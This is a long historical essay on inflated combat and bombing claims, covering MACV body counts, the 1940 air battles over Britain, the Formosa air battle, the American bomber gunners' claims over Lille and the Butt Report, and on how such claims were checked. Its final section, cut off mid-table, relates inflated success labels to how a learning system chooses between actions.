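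The War College chose able, well-educated officers rather than a representative sample, and it collected their impressions without checking them against records. Its finding about rank is still directly relevant to aggregation. The more senior the officer, the smaller the gap he saw between the Army's ideals and its practice. Senior officers may have been defending themselves, or the bad news may never have reached them.

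Pressure also came from Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the statistics he favoured to argue that the war was going badly. Moïse writes that McNamara was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it never happened again.

MACV checked its body count against 70 captured documents, from which it estimated about 58,000 enemy killed in 1966. This was some 4.5% more than the count and seemed to support it. But the Pentagon analysts found that MACV had treated every document as covering one month. One unit of 596 men had lost 67 over six months, and MACV had entered all 67 as a single month's deaths. When the analysts corrected for the periods covered, the estimate fell below the body count. They found no sign that the mistake was deliberate, but it favoured MACV.

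### Interest or honest error

People with nothing to gain make large errors too. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) studied 187 people who graded disaster damage to buildings from aerial pictures. Nearly all were school students, who earned community service hours regardless of the grades they gave. A committee then reviewed the grades. When it changed the severity grade for photographs from crewed aircraft, it raised it 62% of the time, so the graders' errors were mostly understatements. For satellite pictures, it lowered the grade in 56% of such changes, so the errors were mostly overstatements.

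The satellite result is the weaker of the two because the researchers kept only the highest grade when a building was split across several pictures. They did this before the committee saw the grade, and it pushed the students' labels upwards. The understatement in aircraft photographs appeared despite that rule. The committee also judged from pictures, and the source of the pictures affects the damage labels. For the same 15,814 buildings, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, found that labels from satellite pictures showed at least 20% less damage than those from drone pictures.

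So a poor view can lead disinterested reporters to overestimate or underestimate, whereas combat claims are usually too high. This is only weak evidence that a reporter's interest matters, because double counting could also explain the difference. Several pilots could claim the same aircraft, which can only raise the total, while each building received one final label.

Numbers that the reporter would like to be small are more revealing. In his despatch in The London Gazette, Dowding wrote that the Germans might have been deceived about British losses, but "they know they were lying about their own". The German High Command publicly admitted only about half its losses, and clouds or a crowded sky could not explain the difference.

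MACV's figures fit the same pattern, overstating enemy deaths while understating enemy strength. By mid-1967 even the lowest estimates its analysts could defend put enemy strength well over 400,000, but the press had been given a figure of 297,000. The intelligence chief told his officers that headquarters would not accept anything higher. In October MACV dropped the militias and political workers from the total, which fell to 235,852. One of the analysts later published an account titled "Being Ordered to Lie". Limited information might explain either error, but it does not explain why both made the war look more successful.

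Interest has less effect where reporters have little room for judgment. Low American casualties would also have suited the government, yet Moïse finds the weekly, monthly and yearly figures for Americans killed in combat quite accurate. Each of those deaths was of a named person with a family, which left little room for judgment. Some figures were also too low for reasons other than interest. MACV reported 9,469 South Vietnamese combat deaths for 1966, when the true figure was 11,953, because the reports it relied on left out men who reached medical care and then died.

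Civilian deaths should show the effect of interest most clearly, because counting a civilian as an enemy soldier adds a success and removes a harm in the same entry. Officials could also misrecord harm that investigators had confirmed. Nelson describes a 1970 case in which Army investigators established that three soldiers had tied a corpse to their truck. The soldiers received reprimands, but the Army closed the case as "unsubstantiated". A former official of the investigating command blamed such poor work on an undertrained and overwhelmed staff, so even here the motive is uncertain. Comparing official counts of civilian dead with independent ones would test the effect on a larger scale, but only where investigators had reached the site, because a bomber crew that cannot see inside a building will miss the people in it regardless of what the crew wants to report.

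The RAF's defenders have a good case against the charge of lying. Philip Noel-Baker told Parliament in 1947 that pilots had made their claims in good faith, and Dowding wrote that intelligence officers had questioned pilots individually after combat. Both men were speaking for the service, but the evidence mostly supports them. Price found an individual combat report behind each of the 185 claims and concluded that nobody had inflated the number for propaganda. Pilots also had much the same reasons to want victories in July as in September, but their claims roughly matched German losses in the opening weeks and were more than three times the actual losses on the most crowded day.

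Even a pilot reporting in good faith may settle a doubtful case in his own favour without noticing, if he badly wants a victory. To separate the causes of false claims, historians would need to match individual claims to individual aircraft. Several claims for one wreck indicate double counting, and a claim for a bomber that returned damaged indicates that the pilot saw only part of what happened. A claim with no aircraft nearby suggests invention, or at least serious confusion. To isolate wishful thinking, researchers could show the same film of an attack to people who would gain from a success and to people who would not, and compare how often each group reported one.

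## What commanders decided on the strength of inflated claims

A headquarters learns from results roughly as a trained system does. It orders an attack, receives a report of what the attack achieved, and then repeats or drops the method. It also counts the crews that fail to return, and no claim can hide those losses.

Inflated claims do damage only when they change what commanders do. It is hard to prove that a claim changed a decision, because commanders nearly always had other reasons for it as well. The order of events can rule out some cases, since a claim cannot have caused a decision that came before it.

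### The air battle off Formosa

In the autumn of 1944 Japan expected the Americans to land in the Philippines. Its plan, called Sho ("Victory"), was to keep most aircraft out of reach while American carriers attacked the defences, then send every available plane and ship against the invasion fleet as it landed. On 10 October the 17 carriers of Admiral William Halsey's fleet struck Okinawa, and on the 12th they attacked Formosa, now Taiwan.

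Bates (1953) reconstructs the Japanese decisions, mostly from wartime dispatches, in *The Battle for Leyte Gulf*, an analysis for the US Naval War College. The commander of the Combined Fleet, Soemu Toyoda, was on Formosa with a very small staff, so his chief of staff in Japan, Ryunosuke Kusaka, issued most of the orders. At about 10:30 on 12 October, Kusaka committed the land-based air forces against the American carriers without waiting for a landing. Forty minutes later he added the aircraft from Japan's carriers.

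The staff departed from the plan before Japanese crews had claimed to have sunk any of Halsey's ships, so such claims cannot explain the decision. Toyoda said after the war that a serious blow to the carriers would have delayed the landing. He and his staff also trusted a new unit, the T Attack Force, which had trained to attack ships in darkness and typhoons.

The unit was less capable than they thought. Admiral Shigeru Fukudome, who commanded it, describes its crews in an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Half the force came from the Army. The Navy estimated that a new flyer needed three years' training to attack ships at night, but these men had received between two and six months. Almost none could tell one type of ship from another. Fukudome asked each airman whether he had ever seen a submarine, and many had not.

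The table compares the crews' claims with the estimates that Japanese headquarters made from them and with the real damage.

| Attack | Crews' claims | First estimate at headquarters | Estimate on the evening of 14 October | Real damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October | 10 ships on fire, 4 of them sunk | 2 ships sunk, 2 damaged | 6–8 carriers sunk | None |
| 13 October | 3 carriers, 1 battleship and 1 cruiser sunk; 2 carriers damaged | 6 ships sunk or on fire | 3–5 carriers sunk | Cruiser *Canberra* crippled, carrier *Franklin* slightly damaged |
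| 14 October, dusk | 3 carriers, 1 battleship and 1 cruiser sunk | – | – | Cruiser *Houston* crippled |

Headquarters first halved the crews' count of ships sunk in the 12 October attack, which was sensible, though the estimate was still too high. A day later Kusaka told every admiral in the fleet that the attack had sunk six to eight carriers, more than the crews had claimed. Bates found no new evidence for the increase and wondered whether the staff wanted to raise morale.

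### How the reports travelled, and who doubted them

Captain Shuzo Kuno, who led the T Attack Force from a base in southern Japan, sent his results to Fukudome on Formosa. He also radioed them directly to the Combined Fleet and to Imperial General Headquarters in Tokyo. Any correction Fukudome made would therefore have reached them separately from the original claim, if at all.

Fukudome writes in the U.S. Naval Institute account that he saw at once that Kuno's report was exaggerated. He had studied earlier claims and concluded crews magnified their successes, so he assumed about a third of this report was true. But he had no grounds for rejecting any particular claim unless it was plainly a duplicate. He learned after the war that the real result was less than a tenth of what Kuno had reported.

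His discount would have misled him even if everyone had adopted it. A third of nine to thirteen carriers is three or four, which would still have been a great victory and a good reason to keep attacking. The correct number was zero, and discounting a claim by a fixed fraction can never reduce it to zero.

Fukudome was writing years later about his own failure, and his memory was imperfect. He dates the T Attack Force's first night attack to 13 October, but the dispatches date it to the 12th. The doubts of two officers with the main battle fleet, then near Singapore, are better documented. Matome Ugaki, who commanded a battleship division, wrote in his diary that exaggeration could be good for morale but that the men directing operations must not get carried away by it. The fleet's commander, Takeo Kurita, later reported that he had disbelieved the claims and expected an invasion. Bates suspects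 some hindsight, but late on 14 October, a couple of hours after Kusaka's message, Kurita's chief of staff signalled that the ships were preparing for battle.

Toyoda also said after the war that he had known to discount the claims, but his orders suggest he believed a good deal of them. He had questioned some of the returning airmen himself, and just after six o'clock on 14 October he announced that the enemy was "retiring in defeat". The pattern of American raids gave him some independent support. Aircraft had attacked Formosa for much of the day on the 12th and 13th, but on the 14th they made a single raid and left, which was consistent with a retreat. Halsey had actually ordered that raid to protect the crippled *Canberra*, and two of his four carrier groups then left to refuel.

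On 16 October Japanese search planes reported groups of two, four and seven American carriers, thirteen in all. That afternoon Imperial General Headquarters announced that Japanese forces had sunk eleven carriers and damaged six, a total equal to all seventeen of Halsey's carriers.

### What the Formosa claims changed

The claims prolonged the air offensive. Bates attributes the general attack of 14 October to both the success reported the day before and the American raids themselves. Japan sent out more than 400 aircraft that day. Many never found the enemy, and the rest crippled the *Houston* and slightly damaged the carrier *Hancock*.

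On 14 October Kusaka also ordered a force of cruisers and destroyers under Kiyohide Shima to finish off damaged American ships, an order that made sense only if the carriers were beaten. Halsey learned that the Japanese believed this and used his two crippled cruisers as bait. His search planes found Shima's force on the 16th, but their report arrived so garbled that his staff took more than an hour and a half to decipher it, and the Japanese escaped.

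The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Battle of Leyte Gulf in Detail* credits Shima with recognizing that the pilots' claims were inflated and turning back. The chronology in Bates suggests a simpler reason: Shima sighted American fighters, turned north, and then learned that at least six carriers were operating nearby.

Japan's greatest loss was in aircraft. Bates estimates that it lost 492 in the three days off Formosa. The Americans believed they had destroyed 655, about 1.3 times as many. Between 10 and 17 October, Japan lost about 965 aircraft, including those lost over the Philippines and Okinawa and three-quarters of the T Attack Force. The Americans began landing on Leyte, in the central Philippines, on 20 October. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the remaining Japanese aircraft there could attack the Americans or protect Japanese warships, but not both.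 Kurita's fleet sailed without air cover, and Japan's four available carriers went to sea as decoys with about 110 aircraft between them.

The claims caused only part of this. The Japanese lost many of the aircraft defending Formosa, including about a third of Fukudome's fighters in the first American attack, before any Japanese crew had reported sinking a ship. Kusaka had also taken the carriers' aircraft before the claims. Bates doubts that the fleet would have had effective air cover in any case, because Japanese warships generally could not communicate with land-based aircraft. The claims made a gamble already under way look successful and encouraged the staff to commit more to it.

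The inflated claims may also have delayed Japanese preparations for the landing on Leyte. Japanese intelligence had predicted that carrier raids and bombing from China would come before an invasion of the Philippines, and both had now happened. Toyoda still does not seem to have expected a landing soon. Belief in a victory over the carriers would explain this, but so would a reconnaissance report of 15 October that wrongly placed four carriers and twenty transports at anchor in the Admiralty Islands, well over a thousand miles from Leyte. Much of the invasion force was already at sea by then.

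The search reports of 16 October only partly corrected the Navy's picture. Fukudome writes that they convinced him the damage was slight, and he hurried to move his forces to the Philippines. But that afternoon Kusaka told Kurita to prepare for a decisive battle to "augment the enemy losses". Kurita worked out that he could not arrive before 22 October, by which time the Americans might have left. Bates suggests that Kusaka may have been desperate and thinking badly, or may have wanted the fleet ready for an invasion without admitting that the air battle was lost.

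The Army had less chance to correct its view, because the Navy did not share its new assessment. The Army had planned to fight its main battle on Luzon, the largest island of the Philippines. Believing that the American carriers were badly weakened, its leaders decided to fight on Leyte instead and shipped in troops under American air attack. This is the clearest case of the claims changing a decision, though the Army had another reason to fight on Leyte, since American airfields there would have threatened Luzon.

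### German estimates of the RAF

The German air staff in 1940 made a similar mistake more gradually. It estimated British fighter strength by taking a starting figure, subtracting losses and adding new production. In mid-August it calculated that the RAF had about 900 fighters at the start of July, had since lost about 770 and had received about 300 replacements. That left about 430, of which perhaps 300 were fit to fly. The RAF actually had more than 600 fit to fly.

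In a running total of this kind, every false victory stays in the sum until somebody recounts. The German count of British losses that August was several times too high, and German intelligence also badly underestimated the output of British factories, which were producing more than 400 fighters a month. Over those six or seven weeks, the production error alone came to at least 300 aircraft, so the estimate of remaining British fighters would have been far too low even if every German pilot had reported accurately.

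On 3 September Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, discussed the next step with his two main commanders in the west. Albert Kesselring believed the RAF was almost finished, but Hugo Sperrle thought it still had about 1,000 fighters. Göring sided with Kesselring, and four days later the Luftwaffe turned from the RAF's airfields to London, partly to force the last British fighters into battle.

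The low estimate made this a reasonable plan, but Göring had other reasons to adopt it. British bombers had hit Berlin in late August and Hitler wanted revenge. An invasion also had to come before the autumn storms, which left little time to keep attacking airfields. The estimate probably did more to make the decision look militarily sound than to cause it. Sperrle's dissent gave Göring a more cautious reading, but he chose the one that suited a policy Hitler already favoured.

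Officers had told many German bomber crews that the RAF was down to its last few dozen fighters. At midday on 15 September, more than 250 intercepted them. On 17 September Hitler postponed the invasion indefinitely. His reasons included German losses on the 15th, the weather and the strength of the Royal Navy.

### Bombers without escorts

American airmen believed before the war that heavy bombers flying in close formation could defend themselves with their own guns. Gunners' claims during the war seemed to confirm this. In October 1942 Ira Eaker, who led the American bombers in England, predicted that 300 of them could attack any target in Germany by day and lose fewer than 4%.

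The raid on Regensburg and Schweinfurt in August 1943 tested the prediction. Sixty bombers, about 17% of the force, failed to return. The gunners claimed nearly five fighters for each bomber lost, but their claims were at least six times too high, and they had actually destroyed less than one. The Luftwaffe could not have survived many battles at the claimed rate, so commanders could present the missing crews as a loss necessary to wear down the German fighter force.

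Despite the claims, American commanders waited nearly three weeks before sending bombers deep into Germany again, and then lost 45 on a raid against Stuttgart. In October they returned to Schweinfurt and lost another 60, about a fifth of the force. The next day Eaker compared the German defence to the last struggles of a dying monster. His gunners' claims, again several times too high, would have supported that view. He still asked Washington for more long-range fighters and extra fuel tanks to extend their reach.

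Eaker's optimism about the Germans was consistent with the claims, but he asked for fighters because of his own force's losses. The Americans stopped sending unescorted bombers deep into Germany for the rest of 1943. They resumed deep raids in strength in February 1944, escorted by long-range fighters.

The claims may have delayed this change by making the losses easier to bear, but probably not by much. Henry Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, had demanded long-range escorts in June 1943, two months before the first Schweinfurt raid, but few were ready by October. Without escorts, Eaker's alternatives were to attack nearer targets or stop attacking by day, which would have undermined the case for an independent American bombing campaign. The claims mainly helped excuse a decision he had strong reasons to make anyway.

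### What losses could correct

Eaker had predicted that fewer than 4% of his aircraft would be lost. The prediction failed quickly because anyone could count the missing aircraft at his own airfields. The Luftwaffe's error about the size of the RAF lasted longer because its crews could see British fighters only when they came up to fight, but the error was obvious to crews who expected a few dozen fighters and met hundreds.

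Commanders knew their own losses, but could not judge from them what an attack had achieved. The Americans abandoned unescorted raids without finding out how few fighters their gunners had shot down. The Japanese knew that 42 aircraft had failed to return on 12 October. Sinking several carriers would have justified that loss, but the attack had achieved nothing. They could learn this only by searching for the enemy again, and when search planes did so, the Army did not hear what they had found.

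A false report of success can also discourage anyone from taking that second look. In August 1940, German intelligence wrongly wrote off eleven British airfields. A staff that believes an airfield is gone has no reason to send anyone back, so it loses no aircraft there and learns nothing more about it. If bomber crews had instead wrongly reported that they had missed one of these airfields, the Luftwaffe would probably have attacked it again and might have discovered the mistake.

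## How armed forces checked claims

The British and American air forces checked crews' claims in several ways before counting them in the official total. The weakest check was questioning by an intelligence officer, who had little to go on except the crew's memory. A witness in another aircraft could give a second account, and a gun camera filmed part of the fight. Photographs of the target did not depend on what the crew believed. The enemy's loss records were the most independent evidence, but few outsiders could read them until the war ended.

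### Questions, witnesses and film

American bomber crews met an intelligence officer as soon as they landed, before they had much time to rework their memories. The officers had trained at a school in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where they learned to assess most of what crews reported, especially about where the bombs fell. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, notes that in late August 1942, a week after American heavy bombers began their campaign from England, the manual's checklist still did not include asking whether other bombers had been firing at the same fighter. The school had drawn on British methods, and the British had little experience of daylight bomber battles over Europe. Without that question, an officer could catch a gunner who contradicted himself but easily miss that a dozen consistent accounts described the same aircraft.

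Questioning the same crews again achieved little. After a raid on Meaulte in northern France on 1 October 1942, officers questioned the crews twice, and the claims still seemed too high. By the end of the year, officers were commonly drawing a diagram of each combat that produced a claim, which made them more likely to notice when two gunners had fired at the same fighter.

The U.S. Air Force's *World War II Aerial Victory Credits*, a guide to the official list of victories, explains that a fighter pilot's claim needed confirmation from either an eyewitness in another aircraft or gun-camera film. A second witness makes it harder to invent a victory, because two people have to tell the same story, but does much less to prevent double counting. Several of the pilots who claimed the Dornier that fell beside Victoria Station in September 1940 could have truthfully confirmed that one another's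 target had crashed.

Witnesses with no claim of their own can also be wrong. On 19 August 1942 American bombers attacked a German fighter airfield at Abbeville. British fighter pilots flew over it the next day and reported that the main aircraft parking area looked "completely demolished", but later reconnaissance showed less damage.

Gun-camera film is better evidence of whether the bullets hit. But the camera ran only while the pilot was firing, or for a moment longer, so the film often ended before the target crashed or recovered. The Dornier that flew home in 1940 with more than 200 bullet hits would have looked like a convincing victory on film. One pilot's film also couldn't show whether others had attacked the same aircraft a minute earlier.

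Review boards could compare evidence from several claimants and divide a victory between them. When two American fighter pilots shot down one aircraft together, each usually received half a credit. But every member of a night fighter crew received a full credit, so one German aircraft could appear two or three times in the list of credits. The U.S. Air Force therefore warns against adding up credits to find the number of aircraft destroyed. The list probably also leaves out some real victories, because an enemy aircraft that managed to land did not count, however badly damaged, and some of the boards' reports have disappeared.

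This system failed for bomber gunners because so many fired at once that no witness could tell whose bullets had brought a fighter down. The Army Air Forces soon gave up trying to award victories to gunners systematically. This change applied only to personal credit. Headquarters still needed to know how many fighters the gunners had destroyed, so it went on counting their claims.

### Lille, 9 October 1942

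On 9 October 1942 the Americans sent 108 heavy bombers, escorted by 156 fighters, to attack the steel and locomotive works at Lille, in northern France. The German fighters largely ignored the escort and attacked the bombers. The Americans lost four bombers. The bomber gunners claimed 102 German fighters destroyed, probably destroyed or damaged, which was more than 15% of the estimated German fighter strength in western Europe.

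British intelligence believed that at most 60 German fighters could have reached the battle. This estimate was a useful check because it did not come from the gunners. It showed at once that the total they claimed was impossible, but not which claims were false. The American command went back to its reports and revised the figures twice.

| Count | Destroyed | Probably destroyed | Damaged | Total |
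|---|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 56 | 26 | 20 | 102 |
| By 24 October 1942 | 25 | 38 | 44 | 107 |
| January 1943 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 57 |
| German records | 1 or 2 | – | 0 | 1 or 2 |

The first revision cut the number of fighters counted as destroyed by more than half, but the total rose. The reviewers had become more cautious in judging how badly each fighter was hit, but they still counted 107 fighters in a battle that could have involved no more than 60. The January total is within that limit, but only if the gunners hit nearly every German fighter present.

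German records list one fighter destroyed in the action and none damaged. A second fighter was lost that day, possibly as an indirect result of the battle. If both count, the overclaim ratio for aircraft destroyed was 28 at first, 12.5 after the October revision and 10.5 after the January one. The German records are more trustworthy than German communiqués because the air ministry's quartermasters used them to work out how many replacement aircraft were needed, so a unit that hid its losses would have received too few.

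The January figures followed new rules the bomber command issued on January 5. An enemy aircraft now counted as destroyed only if someone saw it go down engulfed in flames, break up in the air, or lose a whole wing or tail. Flames from the engine or a missing wheel were not enough, because American bombers had often returned with similar damage. A single-engined fighter also counted if its pilot baled out. The command also told officers to avoid crediting one fighter to several gunners.

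Headquarters applied these rules to every claim made since August. The number counted as destroyed fell by 60%, from 223 to 89. But the number counted as "probably destroyed" rose from 88 to 140, and the total for all three categories fell by only a third, from 410 to 276. Much of the correction therefore moved claims into a lower category.

Even the reduced figures were far too high. The raids on Lille and, in December, on Romilly-sur-Seine had produced the most claims, and after the review they were still credited with a total of 42 fighters destroyed. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, German records show that the true number was certainly no more than seven and possibly no more than three. The corrected total was therefore at least 6 times the true number, and perhaps 14 times.

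Stricter definitions could remove claims for fighters that had only trailed smoke. They were of little use when six gunners each claimed a fighter they had all watched explode, because all six accounts met the definition. To find the duplicates, officers still had to compare the gunners' own recollections of when and where they had fired.

The reviewers also had a stake in the answer. The American official history says it is hard to avoid the conclusion that the early figures reflected a wish, at every level from the crews to headquarters in Washington, to prove the case for daylight bombing. But it attributes most of the error to an honest failure to solve a very difficult reporting problem. The January figures still suited that case, since 21 fighters for four bombers would have been an excellent exchange, whereas the true figure of one or two fighters made it a poor one.

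The new rules made some gunners more careful. A story circulated about a gunner over Wilhelmshaven in January 1943 who saw a fighter blow up less than a hundred yards away but didn't claim it because he hadn't seen it crash. According to the official history, the story was probably invented. Despite the new rules, gunners over Regensburg and Schweinfurt still overclaimed heavily in August 1943.

### The Butt Report

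Claims about bombing are easier to check than claims about air combat, because a town or factory stays where it is. By 1941 some British night bombers carried a camera that could photograph the flare-lit ground at about the moment the bombs fell. An analyst could compare the photograph with a map to work out where the aircraft had really been.

Senior officers suspected that many crews were not finding their targets. In October 1940 Sir Richard Peirse, the new head of Bomber Command, estimated that one in three of the aircraft he sent on shorter raids attacked the main target, and one in five on longer ones. But crews' reports remained the usual evidence for what happened on a raid, and some were wrong. Daylight photographs showed that several oil plants Bomber Command had supposedly put out of action were undamaged and working.

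Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had bomber crews' reports of their raids checked. David Bensusan-Butt, an economist in the War Cabinet secretariat, examined 633 photographs (rounded to 650 in his report) from about 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July 1941. He compared the places in the photographs with the crews' reports and other records of the raids, and finished on 18 August.

*Opening of the Strategic Offensive*, from the British official history of the bombing, reports that one in three of the aircraft recorded as having attacked their target had come within five miles of it. That figure leaves out aircraft whose crews did not report an attack. Among all aircraft sent, the proportion falls by a third, to two in nine.

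The results varied widely with the target and the moonlight. The last column of the table gives each proportion as an overclaim ratio, assuming that every crew that reached its target reported an attack.

| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Came within five miles | Overclaim ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 | 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 | 1.5 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district | 1 in 10 | 10 |
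| Any target, full moon | 2 in 5 | 2.5 |
| Any target, no moon | 1 in 15 | 15 |

The test was lenient, since a circle with a radius of five miles covers nearly 80 square miles, and many of the aircraft that passed would have dropped their bombs in open country. If success means hitting the target, the true ratios were even higher.

A commander who relied on the crews' reports would have badly overrated attacks on the Ruhr compared with attacks on French ports. A harder target raises the ratio of claimed to actual successes even if crews are equally careful, so the difference does not show that they were more careless over the Ruhr.

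### Objections to the photographs

Butt listed several weaknesses in his evidence. A banking aircraft or a late flare could make a photograph misleading, some of the crews' summaries were incomplete, and some photographs showed nothing he could place on a map. Nearly half the photographs had not been taken at the moment of bombing. He included them to test the crews' navigation, rather than the attack itself, by comparing the position each photograph showed with the one the navigator had calculated. Despite these weaknesses, he was confident that the broad picture was right.

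Bomber Command disagreed. Peirse did not think such poor results could have produced the damage his bombers were known to have done. But that damage was in doubt, as the oil plants had shown. Butt's figure for all aircraft sent was also close to Peirse's own estimate from the previous October. The main difference was that Peirse's estimate covered aircraft that attacked the target, while Butt's figure covered aircraft that came within five miles of it.

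Robert Saundby, the command's senior staff officer, had a stronger objection. The photographs came from two months of unusually bad weather and covered only about a tenth of the flights. He also said that squadron commanders tended to give cameras to the crews they trusted least, which would mean the whole force did better than the sample. Sir Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in February 1942, later believed that squadron commanders gave the cameras to their best crews, which would mean the whole force did worse. Assigning the cameras at random would have settled the argument.

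German records from Cologne support Butt's findings without relying on cameras. Between June 1941 and February 1942, crews who said they had bombed the city reported dropping about 6,600 high-explosive bombs and 147,000 incendiaries. *Toward the Offensive*, a chapter from a history of the RAF, compares these figures with the German counts of 1,100 and 12,000. The crews' figures were about 6 and 12 times the German ones, although Cologne was fairly easy to find. These ratios may be somewhat too high, since the Germans could have missed bombs that failed to explode or fell in the fields outside the city, and incendiaries were small and easy to overlook. But counting errors would have to be enormous to explain most of the gap.

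### What changed after the report

Cherwell told Churchill that the figures were striking enough to act on even if they were inaccurate. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, thought they might be very inaccurate but agreed that night bombing was perhaps his greatest operational problem. The RAF had been concerned with how accurately crews aimed their bombs, but an aiming error of 300 or 1,000 yards hardly mattered if the aircraft was more than five miles from the target, so navigation became the priority.

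In the same month as the report, Peirse also asked for a team of scientists to study his command's operations, and it began work in September. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) describes how the team reconstructed each raid from three sources: the crews' reports, photographs taken during the bombing, and photographs that other aircraft took of the damage in daylight.

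The team's study of navigators' logs shows how honest crews could be so wrong. It sampled 178 flights from about 30 raids in 1941, and on 61% of them the navigator never managed to fix the aircraft's position. Those crews had to estimate where they were from their speed, course and the wind, and then look for a blacked-out town. Once they expected to see a particular town, any fire or bend in a river could seem to confirm it.

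Gee, a radio navigation system, came into use in March 1942. The scientists compared the seven months before it with the five months after, using photographs to estimate the share of all aircraft sent that attacked the target area. The share rose from 33% to 44% for German coastal towns and from 23% to 29% for inland targets outside the Ruhr. Most of these places lay beyond Gee's range, so it helped crews on only part of the journey. Only the earlier period included winter, so the change of season would also have helped. But the Air Ministry reported improvement in every kind of weather and moonlight, so the season probably does not explain the whole increase.

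The photographs also affected what the RAF tried to hit. Under a directive of July 1941, Bomber Command was to attack railway centres in moonlight and large industrial towns on darker nights. If most crews could not get within five miles of a target, there was little point in aiming at a railway yard. The Air Staff turned to attacking whole towns, which Portal had favoured since 1940, and planned to destroy 43 of them with 4,000 heavy bombers. In September Portal told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months.

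The planners wanted 18,750 tons of bombs to fall on the towns each month. They assumed that only a quarter of the aircraft sent would attack the target, so the force would have to carry 75,000 tons. They treated poor accuracy as a reason to build four times as many bombers. Churchill pointed out that, by the same figures, perfect accuracy would make the existing force four times as strong. He also doubted that bombing alone could decide the war, though he continued to support building the largest possible force.

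Crews went on making confident false reports. After a raid on Mannheim in May 1942, many were certain that they had bombed the town, and some described recognising its streets and river. *The Offensive at Risk*, from the Canadian official history, quotes Harris's furious reaction to the photographs, which showed that nearly all the bombs had fallen on forest fires and possibly on decoys. He warned that if crews failed like this again, he would send them back to Mannheim until they had done the job properly. The threat would have given crews another reason to report success if Harris had relied on their word, but because he had photographs, they could avoid the extra raids only by finding the town.

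### What photographs missed

A photograph shows where an aircraft was or what a building looks like from above, but commanders usually wanted to know other things, such as how much a factory would produce over the next six months. British analysts estimated this by comparing the visible damage with similar damage to British factories, where they knew how much output had been lost. Their estimates did not depend on the bomber crews, but they still depended on a guess about what had happened inside the factory.

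On 18 March 1943 American bombers attacked the Bremer Vulkan submarine yard at Vegesack, near Bremen, with unusual accuracy. Fifteen submarines were under construction on its slipways. From photographs, Allied analysts judged that seven were severely damaged, including one that had capsized, and six slightly damaged. They expected the yard to finish four submarines instead of seven in the next six months, and to be of little importance for at least a year.

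German records show that work resumed on a considerable scale after one week, and that output was almost normal within six. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* explains the mistake. The analysts had correctly identified which parts of the yard were hit, but most of the bombs that struck the slipways either broke open and exploded weakly or went through the concrete and spent their force underground. The submarines had only a few holes from fragments, but the wrecked camouflage above them made them look wrecked too. Damage to the buildings was severe, and the company claimed more than 4.3 million Reichsmarks in compensation, but the analysts had underestimated how quickly the yard could recover.

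The same thing had happened at Rostock in April 1942. Four nights of raids destroyed 70% of the old town, and some of the bombing photographs showed the Heinkel aircraft factory, the main industrial target. The damage looked catastrophic, but the factory was back to full production within three days.

Analysts made a more lasting error about the submarine bases on the French coast. By the end of May 1943, Allied bombing had left no important building in the port of St Nazaire intact. Karl Dönitz, the head of the German navy, told a meeting that not a dog or a cat was left there or in Lorient. But the Germans had moved the repair shops inside concrete shelters, some with roofs a dozen or more feet thick, and the raids had practically no effect on the submarine fleet. Allied staff could see the ruined towns but not the inside of the shelters. In July an American intelligence report still stated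 confidently that the bombing was delaying submarines in port, and quoted the British Admiralty in support.

The analysts who made these estimates had not flown the raids, but they were hardly neutral. In the first quarter of 1943 the American bombers in England had dropped 63% of their bombs on submarine facilities, so their headquarters had good reason to want the campaign to work. The analysts may have favoured hopeful readings, though the collapsed camouflage at Vegesack could have misled a neutral analyst too. More photographs of the same kind would have led to the same error. To correct it, the Allies needed evidence about the submarines themselves, such as how many left the yard or how long each spent in port.

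### Points for filmed strikes

Under Ukraine's ePoints scheme, military units upload video of their attacks, reviewers award points for what the video shows, and the units spend the points on equipment. The video requirement makes it much harder for a unit to invent a strike than it was for a gunner over Lille.

The video still has many of the limits of gun-camera film. It can show that a drone hit a vehicle, and often what type of vehicle it was, but it may not show whether the vehicle was working before the hit or was repaired later. Two units could film the same burning tank from different angles and both claim points, and reviewers would catch the duplicate only by comparing times and places across units. Because units exchange points for equipment, each has a reason to submit doubtful claims.

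Units also choose what to upload, and they earn nothing for a miss. The resulting archive would contain too few failures to estimate a false-positive rate. A model trained on it to recognise successful strikes would have few examples of attacks that looked promising but failed. Russia's loss records are closed, so historians cannot yet check Ukrainian claims against them, as they checked the Lille claims against German records.

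## What inflated labels do to a learner

A learner that chooses between actions only needs to know which one succeeds more often. Labels can overstate success considerably and still lead it to the right choice, as long as they keep the actions in the right order. Simple algebra shows when the order is preserved.

### The reported success rate

Suppose an action really succeeds with probability *p*, and reports on it have a false-positive rate *a* and a false-negative rate *b*. A report of success can then arise in two ways. Either the action works and the reporter recognises it, which has probability *p*(1 − *b*), or it fails and the reporter passes it anyway, which has probability (1 − *p*)*a*. Adding the two gives

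reported success rate = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

Plotted against an action's true success rate, the reported success rate is a straight line from *a*, for an action that never works, to 1 − *b*, for one that always does. The slope, 1 − *a* − *b*, measures how well the reports separate success from failure. Statisticians call it Youden's index, *J*.

Under uniform inflation, the same straight line relates the true success rate to the reported rate for every action. If the two error rates, *a* and *b*, add up to less than 1, the line slopes upwards and a better action always has a higher reported rate. If they add up to exactly 1, the line is flat and the reports contain no information. Above 1 the order reverses, but this requires very bad reporting, such as passing 60% of failures and only 50% of successes.

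Suppose an assistant has two ways of handling a ticket, which solve 60% and 40% of cases. With either method, operators report success on 30% of unsolved tickets and failure on 10% of solved ones. The reported success rates are then 66% and 54%. Both are too high, but the better method still leads. The main harm is slower learning, because the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12 and the learner needs nearly three times as many tickets to identify the better method with the same confidence.

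### How a worse action comes out ahead

The order can change when *a* differs between actions. In this example reporters never miss a real success, so *b* = 0.

| Action | True success rate | False-positive rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.62 |
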